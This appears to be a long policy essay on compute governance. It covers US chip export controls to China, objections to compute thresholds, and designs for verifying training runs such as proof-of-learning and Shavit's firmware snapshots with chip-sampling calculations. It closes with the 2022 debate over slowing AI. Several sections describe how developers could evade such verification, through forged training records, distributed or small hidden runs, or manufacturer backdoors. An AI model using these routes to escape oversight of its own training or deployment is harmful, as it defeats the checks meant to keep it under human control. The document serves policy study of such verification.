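Counting chips in a warehouse is fairly easy, but finding out afterwards what they computed is much harder, which is why some researchers turned to monitoring on the chip itself. Sastry and colleagues therefore overstate how easily people can measure, report and verify computing power.

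Their list of possible policies includes "Changing the overall pace of AI progress", along with physical limits on how chips can connect to each other. The co-authors disagree about which of these policies would be desirable. In 2021 Anderljung had mentioned slower AI development only as a possible drawback of regulating cloud companies too heavily. Changing the pace of AI progress therefore became a purpose of compute governance in this line of work only after OpenAI's statement of February 2023. Five of the co-authors worked at OpenAI.

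### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and machines for making advanced chips. The new rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992.

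The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that fits into 41,600 cubic feet and reaches at least 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 64-bit numbers, or twice that with 32-bit numbers. The restrictions also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so TSMC, for example, could not simply take over the banned orders. The United States could restrict foreign factories because of the concentration that Khan and colleagues had mapped.

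The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Sastry and colleagues say the general aim of such controls is to slow the technological progress of rivals, especially their armed forces.

The rule applied to Chinese organisations in general, including civilian companies, whereas CSET's proposals had named particular kinds of buyer. Anderljung had feared such a broad restriction in 2021. He wanted the United States to use the chip bottleneck sparingly and pointed out that the country had allowed some supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but he doubted that American politicians would hold back again.

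The US export controls of October 2022 showed that a government could set a technical threshold for AI chips and get the world's leading suppliers to follow it. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that was equally fast but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 complied with the rule, so powerful chips could still reach China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on data exchange, which brought the A800 under the controls.

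The controls did not cover rented computing. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* notes that Chinese companies remained free to train models through cloud providers inside or outside China. In 2021, Anderljung had pointed out the same gap in an older international agreement on export controls. A presidential order of October 2023 was meant to narrow that gap by making US cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

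None of this limited the pace of AI as a whole. American developers could buy as many chips as they could afford, including those that Nvidia could no longer sell to China, and the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. The thresholds applied to the speed of a chip or a supercomputer, not to training compute. A company with slower chips can do an equally large training run by using more of them or running them for longer.

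### The effect on China

Japan and the Netherlands, which supply the machines that American companies do not make, announced their own controls in May and June 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. China responded by restricting exports of raw materials for chip making. Chinese companies were also reportedly stockpiling equipment and materials before further controls took effect.

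Khan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that factories could make 7-nanometre chips with the older immersion machines, which China could still buy. Huawei's sale of phones with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip later in 2023 was therefore not evidence that China had found a way around EUV lithography, though many people took it as a sign that the controls were failing.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, another product that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 thresholds. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut from Kaplan and colleagues gives a training total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half that of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. V3 is therefore evidence that DeepSeek's methods were efficient and that the threshold was badly drawn, but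 not that compute had stopped mattering.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures are roughly right, smugglers brought in about as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were often better.

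American policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply.

The next dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. It is comparatively slow at training but good at running finished models. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called on the government to stop H20 exports and to track chips after export. Shortly afterwards, in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 sales because of the rules on supercomputers. The government allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue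 going to the US government.

The controls have clearly made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China. How much they have slowed Chinese AI is much less certain, because the thresholds kept changing, smuggling made up part of the shortfall, and nobody knows what Chinese developers would have achieved with free access. The policy reversals are perhaps more important for proposals to limit compute growth. Such a limit would have to stay in place for years, but one administration used the chip controls as a security measure and the next treated them as something to trade.

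### Objections to relying on compute

#### Better methods

Algorithmic progress gradually weakens any fixed compute threshold. The 2023 US executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year, then five years later a developer would need only about 4 × 10²³ operations to train an equally capable model.

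Rising budgets push more models over a fixed compute threshold. No publicly known model had reached the order's threshold in February 2024, but Grok 4 exceeded it about fivefold the following year. Over time, such a threshold covers increasingly ordinary models from rich companies and misses increasingly capable ones from small developers.

One reply is that governments can revise the limit, though they may not know how fast methods are improving. A better reply is that new methods also help the developers with the most compute, so those developers are likely to reach each new ability first. Controlling the largest training runs then gives society some warning before the ability spreads. That is enough if the limit is meant to gain time, but not if it is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's reach.

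Some dangerous models may need little compute from the start. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one model already appeared to exceed it when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They accept that compute controls cannot deal with small specialised systems, including military ones.

#### Consumer chips and distributed training

The 2022 export rule made exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips. As these products become more powerful, a developer could buy thousands of them and do what the rule was meant to prevent. A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites, none of which would look suspicious.

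With both methods, the chips in a training run constantly have to share their corrections to the weights, and they sit idle much of the time if the connections between them are slow. Developers therefore usually put their chips in one large data centre.

However, training can be distributed across distant sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the total for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 of the same year. If methods for training over slow connections keep improving, inspectors will have to count chips across many sites instead of looking for one large building.

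Sastry and colleagues advise against closing these gaps by regulating small computers too, because monitoring everyone's machines would threaten privacy. They want rules to cover only industrial-scale AI computing, which leaves some possibility of evasion.

#### Concentration of power

Controls on compute give power to whoever decides who may use it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal to require a licence for large amounts of AI compute. Critics object that licences would keep out new competitors and that large companies might come to dominate the regulator. Export controls increase the power of the few countries that already have advanced chips.

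AI development is already concentrated without such rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing outside China, and by 2024 most major developers of large models belonged to or had partnered with one of them. Hwang predicted in 2018 that the growing importance of compute would favour such companies. Governments can partly offset this by funding computing for universities and public bodies, as the United States, Britain and the European Union have begun to do.

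A growth limit would restrain the largest developers first, since only they train models near it. In that respect, it should be fairer to small companies than a licence that everyone needs. But officials would still decide who gets an exemption, and they would learn commercial secrets that spies would want.

#### Rival supply

Restrictions give the excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry. Anderljung warned of this before the controls existed, and some critics later argued that the United States had acted too early and should have kept China dependent on suppliers in democratic countries. Others reply that China was already seeking independence. Khan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the Chinese government subsidised its chip industry by about $15 billion a year, far more in proportion to sales than any other country did. The controls probably strengthened this existing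 effort, though by an unknown amount.

Anderljung thought the bottleneck was valuable mostly because it kept countries dependent on each other and made it possible to see where advanced chips went. If China could make all the chips it needed, other governments would lose this source of information about its AI projects. They could still agree with China to limit the growth of training runs, but sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would no longer help them check whether China was complying.

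## Proposals for verifying training runs, 2020 to early 2023

Sales records can show who bought AI chips, but not what the buyers did with them. From outside, a data centre training a permitted model looks the same as one training a forbidden model, because they use the same chips and differ only in code and data. An inspector who could read everything on the machines would soon know which kind of model was being trained. But companies don't want to reveal their models and training data, and governments don't want rivals inspecting computers that may also do military work.

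A developer needs a way to prove that it obeyed a rule without revealing how it trained its model. It also has to show that it carried out no other large training runs, which is harder than proving that a declared run was small enough.

### Secure chips and compute accounts

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, collected ways for AI developers to back up claims about their work. Two of its recommendations directly concern training runs.

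The first was to build better security into AI chips. Some ordinary processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area where a program can run without the rest of the machine reading or changing it. A chip can also use a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, which someone far away can then check. This is called remote attestation. By 2020 researchers had trained neural networks inside enclaves on general-purpose processors, but not on chips built specifically for AI. In one test, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and accuracy was 90.8 per cent instead of 92.4.

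The second recommendation was to measure compute more carefully. Developers had no common way of reporting it, and projects are hard to compare when one uses 8-bit numbers and another 32-bit numbers, or when one starts from a model that someone else trained. Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one AI company to account for a single project's compute in great detail, as a trial. With good accounts, an auditor could compare an organisation's computing power with the amount it reports using. For example, 10,000 A100 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 33 per cent utilisation. If their owner reports one run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor can ask how the other two thirds were used.

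Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check developers' claims. They did not recommend that everyone keep such detailed accounts, and they did not propose a limit on compute.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed verifying arms control agreements on AI by inspecting weapons rather than training runs. If a treaty forbade AI to decide when a military drone fires, for example, an inspector would examine only the part of the drone that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The owner could keep the rest of the software secret. The inspector could also look for AI chips inside the drone as a quick first check.

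Inspectors of training runs could use one of Mittelsteadt's tools, the cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically recover the file from its hash. An inspector who keeps the hash of approved software can later check that the owner has not altered the software, without ever holding a copy.

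Mittelsteadt also adopted a standard of success from the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze. Under it, inspectors may miss some violations but must catch any militarily significant one early enough for the other side to respond.

### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a way to prove that someone had carried out the training behind a model. They intended it for commercial disputes. The owner of a stolen model could use the proof to show who had trained it, and a company that paid others to do part of its training could check that they had done the work.

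The method works as follows:

1. The developer records the random weights with which training starts.
2. During training, it records which examples it uses at each step and in what order. It also saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives this record to a checker.
4. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the recorded steps with the recorded examples.
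5. The checker compares its result with the later checkpoint and accepts the segment if the two are close enough. They rarely match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences into the calculations.

Checking only some segments saves a lot of work. Suppose checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 segments of 100 steps each. A checker who repeats 20 segments does 2 per cent of the original computation. If the developer faked a tenth of the segments and the checker picks at random, the chance of testing at least one fake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

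A thief who has only the finished weights would have to invent a series of checkpoints that leads to them. Each training step calculates new weights from the old ones, so the steps are easy to follow forwards. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards takes at least as much computation as training the model honestly. Later papers found other ways to cheat the original scheme.

Proof-of-learning does not keep a developer's training data and weights secret, because the checker needs both. It also proves only that a declared run took place, so a company could supply a perfect record of training one model while training another that it had not declared.

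### Shavit's design

In March 2023, Shavit proposed a system that would let inspectors take any AI chip and find out which training run it had been used for. The design assumes that a developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. Inspections would not stop a government that openly refuses them, but others would know it was not complying.

#### On the chip

Every AI chip would run special firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. At random moments, the firmware would briefly pause the chip and copy the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. It would also calculate a hash of this snapshot and keep the hash where the developer cannot change it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could load harmless weights just before a snapshot.

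The chip would accept only firmware that its manufacturer had signed. Nvidia had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming chips. But an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat such protection, so Shavit also proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that did not want inspectors in its data centre could send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

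#### At the data centre

The developer would keep a record of every training run, much as in proof-of-learning, with the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. Whenever an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to provide the record of the run that produced it.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot holds only part of it. That part is still enough to identify the training run, because it contains millions of values and a different training history is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

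To keep the data secret, the developer and the inspector would use a small group of computers that both of them trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its record. Later it would load the record itself onto the trusted computers, which would confirm that the hashes match, repeat selected segments of the training and test whether the run obeyed the rule. The inspector would learn only the result.

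#### In the supply chain

Inspectors can draw a fair sample only if they know about all the chips. Shavit therefore proposed an international directory of chip owners, which he thought feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Each company that handled a chip on its way to the buyer would be responsible for it, and owners would have to report resales and losses.

### How many chips inspectors need to examine

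Suppose a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of a developer's chips, and inspectors pick 300 chips at random. Each pick misses the run with a probability of 0.99. The chance that at least one of the 300 chips took part is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The result is much the same whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 3 million, as long as the run uses 1 per cent of them.

A chip from the forbidden run provides evidence only if it has saved a snapshot. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip has saved at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. Including this lowers the chance of catching the run in the example from 95 to 94 per cent.

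He calculated his own figures for a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of the end of the run. He assumed that the run lasts a year on Nvidia's H100 chips, which each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full utilisation. The last three columns show how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year, depending on how many the developer owns.

| Forbidden run | Chips the run needs | Developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
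|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 412,000 | Too few chips for the run | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

The first row includes a case almost identical to the 1 per cent example, with 10 chips out of 1,000. The simple calculation gives about 230 inspections for a 90 per cent chance, compared with Shavit's 243. Most of the difference comes from chips that have not saved a snapshot.

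Small runs are very hard to find in a large stock of chips, while the biggest runs are easy to find. Spreading a run over a longer time on fewer chips does very little to hide it, because inspectors then have more chances to find it. Shavit calculated that even making a run take 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to one forbidden run, perhaps on their government's orders. To catch such a run, an international inspectorate would have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to detect runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one person can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency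 (IAEA) employed in 2021.

These figures apply only to runs at least twice the permitted size. Shavit doesn't guarantee detection of smaller violations, because inspectors can't tell from a snapshot early in a run whether the developer went on to exceed the limit. He thought these violations might not matter much, because performance improves so slowly with compute. But under a growth limit of one doubling a year, a factor of two is a full year's growth. Inspectors could instead test for runs half the permitted size, but they would have to examine roughly twice as many chips.

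### Costs and unsolved problems

The running costs come from pausing training to take snapshots, storing training records and checking them. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes. Shavit expected the costs to rise in line with the developer's total compute but could not yet say how high they would be. He pointed out that developers would accept an extra 1 per cent much more readily than an extra 20 per cent.

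The hardest technical problem is detecting forged training records. Proof-of-learning assumes that the forger is a thief who lacks the real record and wants to use less computation than the original training did. In Shavit's proposal, the forger is the developer, which has the real record and may be willing to use twice the original computation to hide what it did. Shavit calls for a method in which checking a record takes at most J computation and producing a convincing forgery takes at least F, where J is small and F is large enough that cheating is not worthwhile. He left finding such a method to future research.

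He did suggest a partial defence, in which the chips could store a hash of the settings and the planned training data at the start of a run. This would commit the developer to them before anyone knew which weights the snapshots would capture. The defence does not work well for reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions produce much of the training data during the run. This gap has become more serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

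Other difficulties concern the chips:

- AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware has no reliable way to recognise training. Some chips would need exemptions, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.
- By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to find some of them.
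- A manufacturer could secretly help its own government by adding a way to switch off the snapshots.

Even if the design worked perfectly, a violator would still have a finished model, which it could copy undetected. Inspectors could reduce this risk by sampling continuously and aiming to detect runs at a fraction of the permitted size, so that they catch a run before it is complete.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

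Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states had ever accepted inspections as demanding as those proposed for training runs. He reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to limit their arsenals, and nuclear test bans.

The strongest inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure and has detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted, though undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Earlier systems did less well. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system considerably. An AI inspectorate that checked only declared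 data centres would have the same weakness.

Baker concluded that, if states prepared in time, the main difficulties he foresaw for AI would be no greater than ones states had already managed. For example, data centre owners may not want to reveal where their buildings are, but the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He estimated that inspections of large-scale AI training would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

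As preparation, he recommended that engineers develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and that governments set up a limited inspection system that they could quickly expand later. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

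The comparison has limits, which Baker partly acknowledges. Governments treat AI as a less urgent danger than nuclear war, so they will probably accept less cost and intrusion. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and chips are neither.

Shavit's research was almost certainly under way before OpenAI's statement of 24 February 2023. His references include a web page he accessed on 3 February. He also cites Baker's study as forthcoming, and Baker describes Shavit's work as concurrent, so each knew of the other's project before publication. Neither states when he began. Shavit did have contact with OpenAI, since he thanks Miles Brundage, who worked there at the time, for feedback.

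### What exists in 2026

#### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. They divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think governments could already do the first two. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored data centre, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

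They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part to fail as the permitted amount of compute falls. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites and used public sources. A government with spies and legal powers could find many more.

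Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 33 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A site just below the detection threshold could therefore carry out a run about five times the size of GPT-4's, but only a fifth the size of Grok 4's. This makes a limit on the very largest runs much easier to enforce than a low cap.

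#### Recording what chips do

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that would report how much compute a developer used, how the chips were connected and where they were. They still listed open questions about how to build such chips after a workshop with hardware specialists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed a rule do not yet exist "at governance grade". Secure enclaves, signed firmware and proof-of-learning software exist, but Shavit's complete system remains a design.

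Researchers are still working on ways to distinguish training from other kinds of computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a workshop paper from the same year on detecting hidden training through telemetry, the measurements computers routinely make of their own operation.

Other researchers want to avoid the problem of training records by having inspectors confirm that a data centre is only running finished models. Running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one. An undated forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, assesses how soon governments could use five such measures.

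| Measure | Purpose | Could governments have it ready within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fast cables between racks of chips | Slows the exchange of corrections to the weights | Yes |
| Install devices that limit data flow | Same | Yes |
| Repeat a sample of the model's answers | Confirms that the declared model produced them | Probably, but perhaps not accurately enough |
| Erase the chips' memory regularly | Deletes any hidden model | Perhaps not |
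| Measure how much computation or memory the declared work needs | Shows that little is left over for hidden work | Probably, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |

The post's author, who had studied the question for about a week, thought that existing prototypes would hardly slow training. A later note in the post expresses more hope about the third and fifth measures and predicts prototypes within months. These measures would suit an emergency halt better than a growth limit, since a growth limit allows some training, which inspectors would have to measure.

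#### Inspections as a way to spy

Better monitoring tools may not make agreement easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. Even a simple series of compute reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, especially if an analyst combines it with satellite images and job advertisements. AI makes such analysis more powerful. Governments may respond by providing less data, which would leave more doubt about their compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

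Daley wants inspectors to be able to prove that they learn only what the treaty allows. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley describes success against a determined state as conjecture.

He also doubts that experts can settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Governments can use a formula like Shavit's to work out how many chips to examine for a 90 per cent chance of detection, but they would still have to agree that 90 per cent is acceptable.

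### What a growth limit adds

#### A verified baseline

A fixed cap on training compute requires only a number, while a limit on growth also requires the size of the largest run when the rule begins. If the rule allows one doubling a year, a developer that reports twice the true size gains an extra year of growth and keeps that advantage for as long as the rule lasts.

Developers under a cap have a reason to underreport their compute, but at the start of a growth limit they also have a reason to overreport it. Snapshots cannot expose overreporting of earlier runs, because the chips used for those runs did not have the firmware. Proof-of-learning is closer to what inspectors need, since it is meant to stop people from claiming training they never did. Shavit suggested that companies voluntarily start publishing hashes of their training records. A hash published before negotiations would at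 least prevent a company from rewriting its record afterwards.

Governments could also agree on a starting figure without verifying it. The growth limit would then work like a cap that rises on a fixed schedule, and nobody could gain by exaggerating the size of an old run. But the agreed figure might be too high or too low, and each side would bargain for the one that suited it.

#### Accounts for each year

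Under a growth limit, the permitted size of a training run changes continuously, so the rule has to specify which date sets the limit for a run. If the limit doubles every year, it rises by 41 per cent during a six-month run. A developer would prefer the date on which training ends. Inspectors would find the starting date easier to use, because they could compare the developer's plan with a known limit before the run begins.

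A limit on growth also needs a unit of compute that stays comparable from year to year, so the difference between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers that concerned Brundage and colleagues matters more here than under a cap. AI chips can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a rule counted them equally, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could use up a whole year's allowed growth without running its chips for any longer.

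A growth limit is in one respect easier to inspect than a fixed cap. The number of chips inspectors must examine is roughly proportional to the world's total AI computing power divided by the size of the run they are looking for. Shavit's formula gives about 3,100 inspections a year for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, if the world has 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, then after five years a fixed cap at that level would require about 300,000 inspections a year, while a limit that doubled each year would require about 9,400.

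#### A rule for adding runs together

A developer could partly train a model and later continue from the same weights. Suppose the limit is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year and 8 × 10²⁶ in the second, and the developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ and then 6 × 10²⁶. Each stage is within the limit for its year, but the finished model has had 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, which is more than either year's limit.

Level caps and growth limits both need a rule for counting earlier training when a developer continues to train an old model, but under a growth limit the rule must also say which year's allowance the earlier training counts towards. Shavit proposed that every run start from random weights that an inspector can check. A developer that continued to train an old model would then have to declare the old and new training as one run. Aguirre's later rule on distillation deals with a similar loophole.

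Deciding what to do is harder when several organisations train one model together. Daley lists this among the questions a treaty would have to settle. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the internet without having to trust each other. Each participant in such a project might stay far below the limit. Inspectors would therefore need to link snapshots from many owners to the same model, and the rule would have to specify who is responsible for the total.

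## The argument over slowing AI reopens, April to November 2022

The work on chips and inspections left open whether anyone should try to slow AI down. Until 2022, most people who feared that advanced AI might kill everyone had set that question aside and concentrated on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They hoped to solve it before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

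People worried about AI had several reasons for not trying to slow it. One was that they expected to fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued for years against calling for a ban. He pointed out that governments could hardly limit fossil fuel emissions even though climate scientists nearly all agreed on the danger. He thought limiting AI would be harder still, because the only acknowledged experts on its long-term effects worked in the industry, as if only petroleum engineers studied the climate. He concluded that worried people should win the industry over first, and that calls for a ban would antagonise it.

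Another argument against slowing down was that if the countries or companies that cared most about safety did so, they would fall behind their rivals and lose their influence over how AI developed. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a later article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, recalls that people in the field preferred to work quietly because political attention might set off a race towards superintelligence.

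They could also have lost friends by campaigning against AI development, because two of the biggest AI safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies such a campaign would have targeted first.

Some even thought that faster AI development was good for safety. Katja Grace's December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answers these arguments and lists several versions of this view. According to one, safety research is most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, so the best plan is to get close to dangerous AI and then stop.

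### Shorter forecasts and Yudkowsky's despair

In the first six days of April 2022, members of LessWrong, an online forum where many of these people write, discussed three new results: DeepMind's Chinchilla findings, Google's 540-billion-weight language model PaLM, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. On 8 April, one member urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, to treat forecasts that AGI would arrive soon as an emergency. The member later retracted the post, but the mood had changed. By July, the forecast on the site Metaculus put AGI only 13 years away.

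Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced on April Fools' Day 2022 that humanity would not solve alignment. The date left some readers unsure how serious he was. He suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, however poor those odds were. On his scale, doubling the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 achieves as much as doubling them from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100.

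In June he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He thought researchers would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited attempts. But he argued that a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone, so they had to succeed on their first attempt with such a system, and they had little time.

In the list, Yudkowsky also said he did not think restraint would prevent catastrophe, because graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. If the strongest developers all held back, they would postpone the deadline, but weaker developers would eventually gain the same ability. Only a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere on Earth would remove the deadline.

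He did not explain how he arrived at the figure of two years. If the followers needed ten years to catch up, restraint by the leaders would help alignment researchers much more.

Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to use an aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He called this a pivotal act, and his example was using the AI to destroy all the world's graphics processors. He offered this example as a rough measure of how powerful the AI would need to be and said he did not advocate it. In April, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to pivotal acts, arguing that a company that plans to shut down its rivals by force gives them good reason to fear it.

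### The proposal to persuade researchers to stop

On 5 April, between Yudkowsky's two posts, the LessWrong user lc asked why people who were so pessimistic did not try to delay AGI. The post compares their situation with Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but does not rely on them. It also gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages Iranian facilities and tries to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. Israeli planners would not be impressed by the argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually, because Israelis are safer each year that Iran does not have it.

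In lc's analogy, alignment research is the missile defence, and someone who expects the defence to fail has more reason to work on delay. lc took only persuasion from Israel's methods, and proposed an organisation that would talk to researchers at the leading AI companies, test which approaches worked, and help those who wanted to leave find other careers.

lc had already tried this on a small scale with EleutherAI, a non-profit group that releases large language models for anyone to use. Many of its members already shared the worries about AGI. After an hour or so of polite argument, some admitted that they might be too fond of publishing impressive work regardless of the danger. The group soon afterwards took some steps towards alignment research, but its standard reply to critics had already mentioned such steps, and lc did not know whether the conversation had made any difference.

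Readers found several weaknesses in the plan:

- Researchers who feel attacked will be harder to persuade later, even with better arguments.
- The people most likely to leave are those who care about safety, so the least careful researchers would remain. lc replied that a worried employee who stayed could still push the company towards safer work.
- Iran is one country with a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges. If DeepMind closed, other laboratories could hire its staff.
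- Pressure can backfire. One reader cited a game-theoretic model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which predicted that sanctions would destroy the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran.

lc answered the third objection by arguing that many companies use machine learning but very few advance it towards AGI, so a change of mind at a handful of them would matter. This was a reasonable description of 2022. lc also said when it would stop being true. Once everyone knew that AGI could be had for somewhere between $1 billion and $10 billion, delaying tactics would probably no longer work, because the leading laboratories would have no important secrets left to withhold.

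#### Whether the subject was taboo

lc wrote that talk of stopping AI researchers was "quasi-taboo" among people who devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe. Kokotajlo disagreed. He had been discussing the idea with various people, on and off, for five years, and they took it seriously even when they rejected it. Another commenter reported feeling inhibited when trying to think about it, much as one might before asking a stranger a silly question. lc then conceded that "taboo" was the wrong word, though the idea had met with odd resistance.

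The votes suggest that the resistance was weaker than it seemed. lc's post has 678 points on LessWrong, about twice as many as Yudkowsky's announcement three days earlier. One reader wondered whether people had been rejecting the idea mainly because they thought everyone else did. That summer Kerry Vaughan, who had worked in effective altruism, wrote on Twitter that AGI companies caused the whole problem. He said that some people in AI safety basically agreed with him but thought he should not say so.

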